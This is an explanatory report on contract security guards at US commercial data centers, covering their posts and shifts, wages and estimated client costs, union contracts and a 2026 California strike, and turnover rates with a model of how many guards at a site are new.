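# Contract security guards at commercial data centers: pay, turnover, licensing, training and capability

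## Who guards commercial data centers and what the job consists of

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies use data centers to run their websites, payment systems and AI models. Some companies fill a whole building, and others rent space in one. Contract security officers usually control who enters commercial data centers in the United States. A security company employs these guards and assigns them to a client's site.

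Allied Universal, the Swedish company Securitas and the Canadian company GardaWorld appear repeatedly in data center job advertisements. Allied Universal reports about 300,000 service personnel in *Security Professional*, a recruiting notice, but not all of them are guards because the company also sells cleaning and other building services. In *Datacenter administrative officer*, an advertisement for a job at a Microsoft site, Securitas reports 355,000 employees in 47 countries.

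The number of contract guards working at data centers is mostly unknown. The best public figure covers one client, Microsoft. According to *Raising the bar for Microsoft datacenter security*, an article Securitas and Microsoft wrote together, over 8,500 Securitas staff work across more than 400 Microsoft data center sites worldwide, or about 21 people per site. A post is a position that someone must staff for set hours, such as a gate or a camera room. Staffing one around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Twenty-one people could therefore cover about five such posts, and fewer in practice because people take holidays and some of the 21 are managers. The average also combines small sites with very large ones.

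### The client, the security company and the guard

The client pays a security company for staffed hours. The company recruits and pays the guards, schedules their shifts and finds a replacement when someone doesn't turn up. The guards have an employment contract with the company and none with the client, but they spend every shift in the client's building enforcing the client's rules. The client's contract with the company can be very large. Microsoft's current contract runs for five years from July 1, 2023 and covers 31 countries, and Securitas (2023) described it as a package of guarding, security technology, risk management and account management.

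The client directs the guards' daily work through post orders, which are written instructions on what the guard at a given post should and should not do. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertises for an in-house data center security specialist who writes post orders, oversees the outside guard force, checks that the vendor meets the service levels in its contract, and inspects posts at random. Guard companies can also help write post orders. At sites other than data centers, Securitas has had "flex" officers, who fill in for absent colleagues, help write them for new accounts.

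Contract guards are easy to confuse with in-house guards and off-duty police officers. An in-house guard (some laws say "proprietary") works directly for the company whose site they guard. RagingWire, a data center operator, told Security Magazine some years ago that it employed all its guards itself because it wanted people with a stake in the company's success. It also wanted people who would deal with plumbing, wildlife and parking. An off-duty police officer is a sworn officer whom a business pays to work extra hours, and in most places the officer keeps police powers while doing so. A guard generally has little more authority than any private citizen.

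A remote camera operator works in a monitoring center and may never see the site. Securitas' *Swing Shift Security Officer*, an advertisement for a job at such a center in Illinois, lists alarm monitoring, emergency dispatch and remote reprogramming of alarm panels as duties. Much of this resembles the work in a data center's own camera room, except that the guard there can send an on-site colleague to the door.

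### The usual posts

The vehicle gate is the outermost post. The guard there checks who is driving in and why, then opens the barrier. At its own sites, Microsoft routes all traffic through a defined access point. Cameras cover the gate, and steel and concrete fencing surrounds the campus.

The next post is the lobby and badge desk, where the job title can sound more like hospitality than security. GardaWorld's *Concierge Shift Lead* lists duties at a US data center that include welcoming visitors, verifying their identity, guiding them, patrolling and checking equipment. Microsoft requires visitors to have approval before they arrive. The guard compares the visitor with a government or Microsoft identity document and issues a sticky badge that opens no doors and expires within 24 hours. An escort stays with the visitor throughout. Everyone passes through metal detection when entering and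 leaving the server floor. Screening on exit can detect stolen disk drives, which are small enough to fit in a coat pocket.

New servers arrive and old ones leave through the loading dock. Guards at Microsoft sites verify that anyone moving equipment in or out of critical areas follows the required procedure. This work is somewhat like a warehouse clerk's, but a mistake could let a server holding customer data leave on a truck.

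Guards at the other posts take direction from staff in the camera and alarm room, which operators call the security operations center. Microsoft keeps a control room supervisor there at all times. When a door alarm goes off, the system brings up live video of that door, and the supervisor tells the responding guard what the camera shows. Securitas' *Control Room Security Officer* lists duress calls, power outages, fire alarms, medical emergencies, employee terminations, traveler assistance and terrorist activity among the incidents control room staff may have to handle. Helping travelers has little to do with a server hall, so that control room probably serves a whole company rather than one building.

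Guards also patrol between the fixed posts. Securitas' *Administrative Officer* describes a supervisory data center job whose holder also fills in for absent guards. The holder may have to walk up to 12 miles and carry a device weighing up to 2.5 pounds for the entire shift. On its marketing page *Data Center Security & Facility Services*, Allied Universal offers clients GPS records of each patrol through a web portal, so they can check that guards are doing the rounds they pay for.

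### A night shift

Data centers never close, and the advertised hours can be hard. Allied Universal's *Data Center Security Professional* (2026), an April advertisement for an unarmed guard in Atlanta, lists shifts from midnight to 8 am Saturday, 8 pm Saturday to 8 am Sunday, and 8 pm Sunday to 8 am Monday, a total of 32 hours of work within 56 hours. An eight-hour shift on Tuesday night completes the week. Allied Universal's *Security Officer Unarmed* (2026), for a dispatch post at a financial company's site in Sterling, Virginia, lists two afternoon shifts followed by three nights from 10 pm to 6 am.

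Operators do not publish their shift logs, so the following account of a night shift is a rough composite drawn from these advertisements and Microsoft's procedures. The times between start and finish are illustrative.

At 10 pm, the guard reads the pass-down log, where the previous shift has noted anything unusual, such as a broken camera or a contractor still on the floor. The two shifts count the temporary badges. Microsoft requires this count at the start and end of every shift. Physical keys stay in an electronic cabinet that opens only with an officer's badge and PIN.

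**11 pm.** The last evening contractors leave. The guard at the desk collects their badges and closes their visits in the access system.

At midnight, the patrol guard walks or drives around the building and the fence line, looking for unlatched doors, damage and people who should not be there.

At 1 am, a door stays open past its programmed limit and an alarm sounds in the control room. The operator checks the live video and sends a guard. On most nights the cause will be something like a technician with a cart. The guard closes the door and the operator records the event.

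If a repair technician arrives at 2 am to replace a failed part, the guard checks for an approved request. Without one, the technician can't enter until someone with authority approves the visit, however urgent the repair.

At 3 am, the guard patrols the interior, checking for water leaks and odd smells as much as for intruders. If the guard notices a leak or a smell, they call the facility's engineers.

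**4 am.** Little happens. The operator watches the screens.

At 5 am, the guards write their shift reports. At a Microsoft site, a security event also requires a formal notification and an after-action report on its cause.

At 6 am, the next shift arrives and counts the badges again. If the relief does not arrive, someone else has to cover the post. Both Securitas advertisements for administrative officers list that duty as part of the job.

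Job advertisements are a fair guide to the ordinary job but a poor guide to the work at any particular building. The duties in the Atlanta notice match, nearly word for word, those in Allied Universal's *Data Center Security Professional* (2025), which advertises a job in Ashburn, Virginia. The Atlanta notice also prefers applicants who hold a Virginia registration, so the company evidently reuses a template.

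### How the work differs by site

The owner of a colocation data center rents space to many customers, who keep their own equipment there. Each customer's staff and repair contractors may reach only that customer's racks, so the guard must determine both whether a visitor may enter and where the visitor may go, relying on authorizations from dozens of companies. Operators that lease out space also differ in whether they employ guards directly or use a contractor. RagingWire kept its guards in-house, while Security Magazine has named Vantage Data Centers as a client of the security contractor Securitas.

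On a hyperscale campus, a very large site built for one cloud or AI company, a single client decides who gets in. The guard force is bigger and has ranks. Securitas's data center job advertisements list screeners, screening supervisors, responders and control room supervisors, with an administrative officer and a site manager above them. The administrative officer sends audits directly to the client's managers. The work is more uniform from site to site, and guards have more ground to cover.

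Guarding a campus under construction is a different job because the fence may be temporary, the entrances move, and the crews change from week to week. Allied Universal offers contractor check-in, mobile patrols and explosive-detection dogs for this phase, then shifts to issuing badges and training guards on the new systems as the building nears completion. Securitas' job notice *Security Officer (12-Hour Shifts)* is for a three-to-six-month assignment at one such site, guarding "sensitive equipment" in shifts from 5:30 to 5:30. Securitas asks for no experience for this job, whereas Allied Universal asks for two years in its notices for finished data centers in Atlanta and Ashburn.

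### Detection, delay and response

Security engineers divide the protection of a site into three functions. Detection means noticing an intruder and confirming that the alarm is real. Delay means slowing the intruder down, with fences, doors, locks and cages. Response means getting people there who can end the intrusion. The three depend on each other through time. A site can stop an intruder only if

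time to confirm the alarm + time for responders to arrive < time the intruder still needs after the first alarm.

Suppose an intruder trips a sensor and needs eight more minutes to reach a server. If the guard takes two minutes to confirm the alarm and the police take another ten to arrive, they will be four minutes too late, however good the cameras are. A stronger fence outside the sensor would not help, because it would delay the intruder only before the alarm.

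Security companies hire data center guards mainly for detection. The control room notice and the construction notice from Securitas both use the industry's standard phrase, that the guard "observes and reports". This means that guards watch, record and call for help, and use force only in self-defense. Guards add some delay by refusing to open a gate or by challenging a stranger. They contribute to response mostly by summoning and directing other people. Despite the job title, a "responder" walks to the alarm to see what caused it, which completes detection as defined above.

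Allied Universal's wording is looser, asking guards to "mitigate unwanted intruders", which could mean anything from asking someone to leave to blocking their way. The post orders have to specify which, and clients rarely make them public. Local police generally have to end a serious intrusion, and they may know little about the building. Goldenberg (October 2026) argued in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* that police chiefs and sheriffs need a say in decisions and the industry's support to plan and train for such emergencies.

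### Who decides what guards a site must have

Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (April 30, 2026) reported that data center owners had largely driven the security requirements for their own facilities, and that the Trump administration had not indicated it wanted new ones specific to data centers. By that account, no federal rule then in force required a commercial data center to post guards or set how many it should have. Witnesses told a House subcommittee on April 29 that the government should do more. State law governs who may work as a guard, which is a separate matter from whether a building needs one.

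*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) found no separate cybersecurity requirements for AI data centers, which policymakers had mostly treated as ordinary data centers. It also describes the Telecommunications Industry Association's four-tier classification, a voluntary industry standard that covers physical security as well as power, cooling and cabling.

Customers also put pressure on operators. A bank that rents space can require guards, cameras and visitor records in its contract, and many customers also want an independent audit. Two common frameworks are ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an American form of audit report on a service company's controls. Both cover physical access, but neither sets a number of guards. Auditors look for evidence that the operator controls entry as it claims to, which helps explain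 why guards spend so much of their shifts on logs, counts and reports. A site with excellent paperwork can pass such an audit and still be poorly prepared to stop a determined intruder.

### Demand for guards in 2026

Demand for security staff at data centers appears to be growing, though the evidence is weaker than headlines suggest. *Demand for Physical Security Workers at Data Centers Is Growing*, a June 2026 Business Insider article, reports that job postings on Indeed mentioning both "physical security" and "data centers" have nearly quadrupled since early 2020. It gives no separate figure for 2026. The count also covers far more than guards, and one job in the article is a program manager's at the cloud company CoreWeave, which pays $143,000 or more a year. Some of the rise may also reflect turnover, since a company may advertise the same post each time a guard quits.

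The people describing the boom also sell services to that market, so they are well placed to notice rising demand but profit when clients believe in it. The article's main sources are Eddie Sorrells, chief executive of the guard company DSI Security Services, and Kathy Lavinder, who runs a recruiting firm for security staff. Bloomberg Government quoted David Britt of Salute, which supplies guards and other services to data centers, on "an incredible uptick" in inquiries during the weeks after drones hit AWS sites in the Middle East. Those inquiries may not lead to signed contracts.

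The security industry as a whole shows no sign of a boom. Securitas (2026) reported organic sales growth of 0 percent in July to September, or 3 percent after adjustment. In the previous quarter the group's sales were also flat, while its technology business grew 5 percent, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Securitas Reports Stronger Technology Pipeline Despite Growth Headwinds* (2026). These worldwide totals include airports and offices, so data center work could still be growing fast. Only about one in forty Securitas employees work on the Microsoft account, and even a sharp rise there would barely change the totals.

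New data centers may not bring a proportional increase in guards. McErlaine (2026) reports in *Security Services in the US Industry Data and Analysis* that remote detection and AI monitoring have let many clients across the security services industry cut or eliminate their physical security staff. When Securitas renewed its Microsoft contract in 2023, one of its stated goals was a better balance between guarding and technology.

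## What guards are paid and what a guarded post costs

The pay rate is the guard's hourly wage. The client pays the security company a higher hourly amount, the bill rate, which also has to cover payroll taxes, insurance, uniforms, supervisors, office staff and profit. Total compensation falls between the two and consists of the pay rate plus whatever the company spends on the guard's health insurance, paid leave and other benefits.

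Guards on the same hourly rate can differ widely in total compensation. The City of San Francisco's *Labor and Employment Code Article 102.11* sets minimum pay for contract guards on property that the city owns or leases. From January 1, 2026, the basic rate is $21.20 an hour. For a single guard with five years' service, the employer adds $4.08 for health cover and $0.82 for vacation, for a total of $26.10. If the guard insures two or more dependents, the health payment rises to $11.34 and the total to $33.36. Health payments begin only after 90 days, so a new hire on the same $21.20 may cost the company about $12 an hour less than that guard.

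### Official wages for all guards

The best wage data come from a federal survey of employers, which covers guards at every kind of site. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* republishes the national results, and Wagedex's *Security Guards in Phoenix-Mesa-Chandler* those for the Phoenix area, where several companies run data centers.

| Hourly pay, May 2025 | All US guards | Phoenix-area guards |
|---|---|---|
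| 10 percent earn less than | $14.52 | $15.96 |
| 25 percent earn less than | $16.93 | $17.43 |
| Median | $18.28 | $18.41 |
| 25 percent earn more than | $22.21 | $21.28 |
| 10 percent earn more than | $28.29 | $26.58 |

The Phoenix figures other than the median are annual wages divided by 2,080 hours, a full-time year. The median hourly wage for all US workers in the same month was $24.51, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The typical guard therefore earned about 75% as much as the typical worker.

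A year earlier the guard median was $18.45, according to *Security Guards salary* (2026), a page of republished federal data. The drop of 17 cents is less than one percent and could easily come from the survey method, or from a shift in which employers have guards, rather than from pay cuts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics builds each estimate from six rounds of responses that span three years, and it uses a model to fill in for the establishments that do not respond, about a third of the total. Still, the drop suggests that the median was not rising fast. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that guard wages had stayed at around $17 an hour for 15 years, presumably after adjustment for inflation.

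Security companies pay less than some other employers of guards. Guards in the industry that includes security companies earned a median of $37,530 a year, or about $18.04 an hour, in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers*. The median was about $21.20 an hour in education and in health care. The national median overstates a contract guard's pay only slightly, because the security industry employs 59 percent of all guards.

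The official wage leaves out overtime, benefits and shift differentials, which are extra pay for working nights or weekends. It may therefore understate what a data center guard on permanent nights earns.

Annual figures need more care than hourly ones because the survey generally converts between the two by assuming a full-time year. Stand for Security (2026), a union campaign, cites a UC Berkeley Labor Center report that put median guard pay at $18.70 an hour and $36,282 a year. Full-time work at $18.70 an hour would pay $38,896 a year. The two medians need not describe the same guard, but we would expect such a gap if many guards work part-time or are out of work for some weeks of the year.

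An industry survey gives a rougher picture from the employers' side. Trackforce, which sells workforce technology to security companies, asked them what they pay. ASIS's *Guarding Companies Face the Challenge of High Turnover* reports the answers for unarmed guards:

| Hourly pay for unarmed guards | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| $7.25 to $13.00 | 6 percent |
| $13.25 to $18.00 | 32 percent |
| $18.25 to $25.00 | 40 percent |
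| More than $25.00 | 9 percent |
| Company employs none | 12 percent |

These are percentages of companies, so a firm with 50 guards counts as much as Allied Universal. They don't measure what a typical guard earns, but few companies appear to pay unarmed guards more than $25. The pay bands for armed guards were higher.

### What data center jobs advertise

The federal survey has no separate category for data center guards, so job advertisements are the main evidence on their pay. The Sterling entry below comes from the Allied Universal notice for the dispatch post at a financial company's site. The other entries were on two ZipRecruiter pages in June 2026, *Security Guard Data Center Jobs* (2026) and a similar page for contract data center security.

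| Place | Job | Hourly pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa, Arizona | Unarmed patrol and access control | $16.00 to $18.75 | June 2026 |
| Fairburn, Georgia | Data center security officer | $19.50 | June 2026 |
| Sparks, Nevada | Guard at a data center under construction | $20.00 | June 2026 |
| Goodyear, Arizona | "Rover" on patrol | $22.00 | June 2026 |
| Hillsboro, Oregon | Data center security officer | $23.50 | June 2026 |
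| Fairless Hills, Pennsylvania | Supervisor | $25.00 | June 2026 |
| Sterling, Virginia | Dispatch and alarm monitoring | $28.50 | March 2026 |

The Sterling job pays $6.50 an hour more than the one in Goodyear, and the requirements probably explain much of the difference. Allied Universal wanted the Goodyear guard to have six months of security experience, an Arizona guard card, a clean driving record and a willingness to work outdoors. It required data center security experience for the Sterling job, along with at least two years in police work, military police or corrections. The Sterling guard watches alarms and cameras and directs other guards by phone and radio.

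People with that background can earn decent money elsewhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put 2024 median annual pay at $57,950 for correctional officers and bailiffs, or about $27.86 an hour, and at $77,270 for police and detectives, or about $37.15 an hour. Allied Universal's $28.50 an hour roughly matched the corrections median but was well below the police median.

Advertisements are weak evidence of pay. They show what a company offers new applicants, which may differ from what guards already at the site earn. They do not show how many people took the job at that rate or whether the company later had to offer more. Companies advertise more when guards keep leaving or few applicants qualify, so a handful of notices is not a fair sample of posts. Counting notices does not help either, because the Hillsboro job appears repeatedly on the same page.

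Benefits are hard to compare from notices. The Goodyear job comes with medical insurance, a retirement plan and 40 hours of vacation after a year at eligible sites. Allied Universal pays time and a half on seven holidays a year, but only to guards who work them. Under San Francisco's rules, a guard who has the holiday off still gets eight hours' pay.

The job board's averages are worse evidence than the individual notices. ZipRecruiter gives an average of $19.03 for data center guards but reports that most earn between $15.38 and $18.75, which is entirely below that average. A few high salaries could explain this, and so could bad matching. The same search returned jobs at a shopping center in Anaheim, a rehabilitation center in Joliet and a country club with a fitness center in Wilmington. If the average draws on the same matches, it includes jobs outside data centers.

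### Whether data centers pay a premium

Data centers might pay guards more than other sites do because the equipment inside is valuable. The Phoenix area allows the most direct comparison, since the official wage figures and two of the advertised jobs are from the same local labor market.

The Goodyear data center job, on the west side of the metropolitan area, pays a clear premium. Its rate is 20 percent above the Phoenix median for guards and falls in the top quarter of local pay. The Mesa data center job, on the east side, pays no premium. Its range starts at about the 10th percentile for Phoenix guards and ends just above the median, and its midpoint, $17.38, falls in the bottom quarter.

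Elsewhere the only comparison available is with national wages, which is weaker. The Fairburn rate is 7 percent above the national median, Sparks 9 percent, Hillsboro 29 percent and Sterling 56 percent. These figures omit the Pennsylvania job because the official guard category does not include supervisors. Hillsboro is near Portland and Sterling is near Washington, and guards at offices in those areas may also earn more than the national median. *Security Guards salary* lists the District of Columbia as the best-paying jurisdiction for guards, at $63,130 a year or about $30.35 an hour, which is more than the Sterling job pays. The District is an imperfect benchmark for a Virginia suburb, since many of its guards probably work at federal buildings, but its wages make it hard to believe that data center work accounts for the whole 56 percent.

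Other differences inflate the apparent premium. The advertisements are about a year newer than the official wages, so they include any raises since then. All the Hillsboro schedules fall between 4 pm and 8 am, and the $23.50 may include extra pay for those hours. The official figures exclude such pay. The advertisements are consistent with a modest premium at some data centers and none at others, but seven advertisements are too few to establish what is typical.

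### The cost of one post

Over a year, the 4.2 full-time guards behind a round-the-clock post have to cover 8,760 hours. At Goodyear's $22 an hour, the basic wage bill is

8,760 hours × $22 = $192,720 a year.

The real wage bill would be a little higher. If four guards split the week evenly, each works 42 hours, and the overtime premium adds about $4,600 a year. Time and a half on seven holidays adds about $1,800. Each guard's 40 hours of vacation costs $880, and someone else has to cover the shifts.

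Estimating the client's cost from wages requires a markup. Mewayz's *Security Guards and Patrol Services*, a profile built on industry totals, lists receipts of $37.27 billion and a payroll of $23.44 billion for the US guard industry, or $1.59 in receipts for each dollar of payroll. Multiplying the basic wage bill by this ratio gives a client cost of about $306,000 a year, or a bill rate of about $35 an hour. Other pay rates give the following results.

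| Pay rate | Wages for one post, per year | Estimated bill rate | Estimated cost to client, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.00 (bottom of the Mesa range) | $140,000 | $25.44 | $223,000 |
| $18.28 (US median) | $160,000 | $29.07 | $255,000 |
| $22.00 (Goodyear) | $193,000 | $34.98 | $306,000 |
| $28.50 (Sterling) | $250,000 | $45.32 | $397,000 |

These estimates are for an average client and could be too high or too low. The payroll figure includes managers and office staff, so the markup on guards' wages alone must be higher than 1.59. But a cloud company that buys hundreds of posts can presumably negotiate a lower markup, and some receipts may come from things other than guards' hours, such as vehicles.

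Most of the markup covers the company's other expenses, not profit. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for Security Guards and Patrol Services* (2024) puts the industry's revenue at $32.2 billion in 2022, and its *Expenses for Security Guards and Patrol Services* (2024) puts expenses at $27.2 billion. That left about 16 percent of revenue before income tax, which would be around $5.50 on a $35 bill rate. Subtracting that and the guard's $22 would leave about $7.50 for the company's other expenses. This split is only a rough guide because it combines two sets of industry figures that give different totals for revenue.

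Actual bill rates are easier to find for government clients than for data centers. Govly, a website that tracks public contracts, lists an agreement for Allied Universal to provide armed guards to a social services agency in Orange County, California. Hourly rates run from about $24.74 to $73.68 depending on role and overtime, with monthly vehicle fees on top. The estimated $35 falls inside that range, but the range is too wide to lend the estimate much support. The contract is capped at $150,000 for about two years. Even at the lowest rate, staffing a single post around the clock would cost about $217,000 a year, so the agency is evidently buying much less coverage than that.

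Five round-the-clock posts at a data center, about as many as Securitas could staff at an average Microsoft site, would cost a US client roughly $1.5 million a year if the guards were paid $22 an hour. Each extra dollar of hourly pay would add about $70,000 a year if the security company kept the same markup.

### Union contracts

Security companies compete partly on price. A company that raises pay on its own has to accept a smaller profit or risk losing the client to a cheaper rival. A union contract that covers all the big companies in a city reduces that risk, because those companies all have to pay at least the same wage.

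Several such contracts changed in late 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that guards in Philadelphia won raises totaling $4.30 over four years, which takes the minimum from $16.25 to $20.55, or about 26 percent higher. Paid holidays went from three to six, and employers continue to pay the full cost of health care. Gabe Morgan of the union 32BJ SEIU credited the deal to both Allied Universal and its clients, who pay the higher bill rate.

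In New Jersey, the same union averted a strike by reaching a tentative agreement with Allied Universal and Securitas for more than 2,000 guards, according to ROI-NJ's *About 2,000 N.J. security officers win pay raises following tentative agreement* (2025). Seattle guards rejected a first-year raise of 30 cents and then authorized a strike. After 11 bargaining sessions, they won what The Stand (2025), a labor news site, described as the highest average increases ever negotiated.

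A guard's pay can exceed the minimum in a union contract. San Francisco's $21.20 rate follows a contract between the union SEIU-United Service Workers West and companies including Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld. In March 2026, while that contract was still in force, Allied Universal offered $25.40 for a control room post at a union site in nearby Santa Clara (*Security Officer*, 2026). The notice does not identify the site as a data center.

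### The California strike of September 2026

The San Francisco contract expired on June 30, 2026, and the dispute over its replacement led to a strike. Press coverage of the strike concerns offices much more than data centers. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) described guards at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce, all employed by outside security companies. The union also has members at hospitals, film studios and transit hubs. Some of its members may guard data centers, but the coverage does not identify any. The dispute is still relevant because the same security companies supply data center guards.

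In April the union, which represents 14,000 guards, began talks with 15 employers. It wanted a path to a minimum of $30 an hour, along with family health care, secure retirement benefits and more training. A state bill also addressed training. SEIU California sponsored it and Allied Universal opposed it, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee.

The union says the companies first offered a raise of 25 cents over four years. That would increase San Francisco's basic rate by about 1.2 percent in total, when Philadelphia guards had just won 26 percent, also over four years. Stand for Security's *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* reports that the companies later made another offer, which the union called inadequate without giving the amount. The 25-cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how far apart the two sides were by September.

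Allied Universal told Local News Matters that it could not comment on the negotiations, that it supported its employees and that it was focused on "maintaining safe and reliable operations." CALSAGA, the trade association for California security companies, argues in *2026 Security Industry Labor Trends* (2026) that pay increases are outpacing inflation and squeezing profit margins. That is hard to reconcile with the official national median, which did not rise between May 2024 and May 2025, although pay may have risen faster since then or in particular cities.

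The guards based their case on the cost of living in one of the country's most expensive regions. 48 Hills' *Security guards protect billion-dollar tech companies—and can't get a decent contract* (2026) cites UC Berkeley figures showing median guard pay in California of $20.09 an hour, compared with $28.16 for all workers in the state. Jerry Longoria, an Allied Universal guard with more than 20 years in the job, said he rented a single room and shared a bathroom and kitchen. Pay varied within the region. Baban Preed, a guard who directs traffic at San Jose's airport, told Local News Matters that he made about $30 an hour after three years.

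David Huerta, the union's president, said that guards at Silicon Valley's tech companies had no family medical benefits. San Francisco's wage schedule, which follows the expired contract, does include employer payments for dependents' health cover, but only after three years of service, so guards who left sooner never received them. The terms in Silicon Valley may have been different.

Tejinder Singh, who works nights at Google's Mountain View campus, said that one or two guards might have to cover 10 to 15 buildings, and that someone had recently broken into a building during a shift change and stolen a laptop. This is one guard's account of an office campus, but it shows how a client can hold down costs without lowering guards' pay, by paying for fewer posts.

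In late August, before any guards walked out, Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days after Allied Universal warned of a strike. The union said it had neither authorized nor threatened a strike for those days. On September 2, its leaders announced authorization for an unfair labor practice strike, which is a strike to protest an employer's alleged violations of US labor law.

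KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reported that thousands of guards across California stopped work on Friday, September 18, and strikers rallied outside Salesforce's San Francisco headquarters. The 14,000 figure in many headlines is the number of guards the union represents, and the number who walked out is less certain.

Neither side appears to have announced a settlement by early December 2026. If the union won $30 an hour, a San Francisco guard on the basic rate would earn $8.80 more an hour. At the industry's average markup, that raise would add about $123,000 a year to the client's bill for each round-the-clock post.

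## Annual turnover and how long guards stay at one site

Annual turnover is the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average headcount. A security company that averages 200 guards and loses 100 in a year has turnover of 50 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because a company may fill the same position several times in one year.

### Leaving the occupation, the employer or the site

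Published turnover rates often do not specify whether guards left the occupation, the employer or the site. A guard who becomes a bus driver leaves the occupation, while one who moves from Allied Universal to Securitas for another 50 cents an hour changes employers but is still a guard. A guard transferred from a data center to a hospital stays with the same company, but the data center loses someone who knew the building. When a client changes security companies, the new company may hire the guards who are already there, so they change employers but stay at the site.

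The official figures come closest to measuring departures from the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects an average of 162,300 openings a year from 2024 to 2034 for security guards and gambling surveillance officers, who held 1,272,400 jobs in 2024:

162,300 ÷ 1,272,400 = 12.8 percent a year.

The number of jobs should barely grow, so nearly all of these openings replace people who retire, stop working or move to other occupations. The openings do not include moves between guard companies.

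Turnover measured at the employer is much higher. The Center for American Progress calculated a rate of 50.8 percent for the security industry in 2023, compared with 38.4 percent for the whole private sector, in *Low Standards Hurt Security Officers' Ability To Make Ends Meet*. The Census Bureau data behind this figure cover everyone who works for investigation and security firms, including office staff and alarm installers. The bureau's standard turnover measure counts only jobs that last at least a full calendar quarter. If the Center used that measure, its figure leaves out guards who quit within weeks.

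If both figures are about right, about a quarter of the people who leave a security company also leave guarding. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups of workers and come from different methods.

There seems to be no national figure for how often guards leave a site, although that rate matters most to a client. It should be higher than the employer's turnover rate wherever companies move guards between sites. A spokesman for the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the largest union of private guards, said in ASIS International's *Strategies for Cutting Turnover* (2006) that people in the industry "are transferred all the time."

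### The claim of 100 to 400 percent

Trade magazines and vendors have put guard turnover at 100 to 400 percent a year for more than two decades. The claim probably came from figures for airport screeners, who worked for outside security companies until the federal government took over screening after September 11, 2001. *Aviation Security* (2000), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that screener turnover was often above 100 percent at large airports and above 400 percent at one.

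ASIS International's *Turning over a New Leaf, The Formula for Fixing Turnover* (2002) cited the audit's results alongside an estimate from the market research firm Freedonia that turnover in the security industry exceeded 100 percent. Security Magazine's *Turn Away Turnover* (2004) gave a range of 100 to 400 percent for security officers in general. It cited no source for the range, but its reading list includes the 2002 article and a work on airport security and the minimum wage. The range is so close to the audit's that someone may well have applied the screener figures to all guards.

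A 2013 article in Security Magazine then gave "nearly 400 percent" as the turnover rate for the whole guard industry and for fast food, though it had originally been the rate at the worst airport. The comparison with fast food also looks wrong, since ASIS International reported turnover of 90 to 100 percent among McDonald's restaurant crews in 2004. *Security Guard Turnover*, an article by the software vendor Belfry, still repeats the range of 100 to 400 percent and credits it to unnamed "reports."

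Some guard forces have had turnover above 100 percent. Stand for Security's *Reducing Turnover Through the Union Solution* (2015) gives an average of 148 percent for non-union buildings in New York City and 5.6 percent for unionized ones. It also reports that turnover at the largest security contractor in Los Angeles fell from 79 to 39 percent in the four years after the guards' first union contract. Stand for Security is a campaign run by the SEIU, a union that had an interest in showing a wide gap, and the unionized buildings may already have been better places to work before the union arrived.

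### Recent rates

In 2006, the SEIU was the source for a national turnover estimate of 100 to 300 percent. *Low Pay, Insufficient Benefits, and High Turnover Across the Security Industry* (2025), from the SEIU's Stand for Security campaign, puts annual turnover at just over 50 percent, a figure it takes from the Center for American Progress. *Beyond Pay Raises*, a marketing page from the workforce technology company Trackforce, gives an average of "30% or more."

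Figures from the payroll-software company TEAM Software suggest higher turnover. *2026 Security Industry Labor Trends* puts the security industry's hire rate at 7.6 percent and its quit rate at 3.5 percent, compared with national rates of 3.6 and 2.0 percent. The national rates are monthly, so the security rates presumably are too. Over a year, hires would equal 91 percent of headcount and quits 42 percent. A company of constant size loses as many people as it hires, so total turnover could be near 90 percent, including dismissals and expired assignments as well as quits. Some of the hires may reflect growth, in which case turnover would be lower.

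A reasonable national estimate of annual turnover among contract guards is about 50 to 90 percent, depending largely on whether the count includes people who leave within weeks.

Better turnover figures are unlikely to appear soon. The *U.S. Contract Security Market White Paper* (2024) from Robert H. Perry & Associates, which brokers sales of guard companies, estimates that the United States has 8,000 such companies and notes that no association of them collects and publishes financial statistics. A GardaWorld executive told Security Magazine that the company's US arm had reduced turnover from one year to the next, but without a rate, the size of the reduction is unclear.

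No government agency, security company or union appears to have published a turnover rate for data center guards. The closest substitute is a remark by Vince Carrabba, who runs a group of guard companies, in Security Management's *Guard Retention Starts with Wages but Relies on Continuous Touchpoints*. He said turnover is often lower at corporate campuses and data centers where guards feel supported than at isolated posts. This is plausible, but he gave no numbers, and some data center posts are also isolated.

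### How many guards at a site are new

A turnover rate can be turned into an estimate of how many guards are new. The simplest method assumes that every guard has the same chance of leaving on any given day, however long they have worked there, and that the company fills each vacancy at once. If T is the annual turnover rate as a decimal and t is a length of time in years, the share of guards with less than t on the job is

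1 − e^(−T × t).

At 100 percent annual turnover, the share of guards with less than 90 days (0.247 years) of tenure is 1 − e^(−0.247), or 22 percent. At 30 percent turnover, it is 7 percent. The last column of the table below applies the same formula to a team of 21, the average number of Securitas staff per Microsoft data center site.

| Annual turnover | Under 90 days on the job | Under one year | Guards under 90 days, in a team of 21 |
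|---|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent | 0.7 |
| 30 percent | 7 percent | 26 percent | 1.5 |
| 51 percent | 12 percent | 40 percent | 2.5 |
| 90 percent | 20 percent | 59 percent | 4.2 |
| 100 percent | 22 percent | 63 percent | 4.6 |
| 400 percent | 63 percent | 98 percent | 13 |

The bottom row gives good reason to doubt the claim that turnover averages 400 percent across the industry, because only one guard in 50 would then have been in the job for a year.

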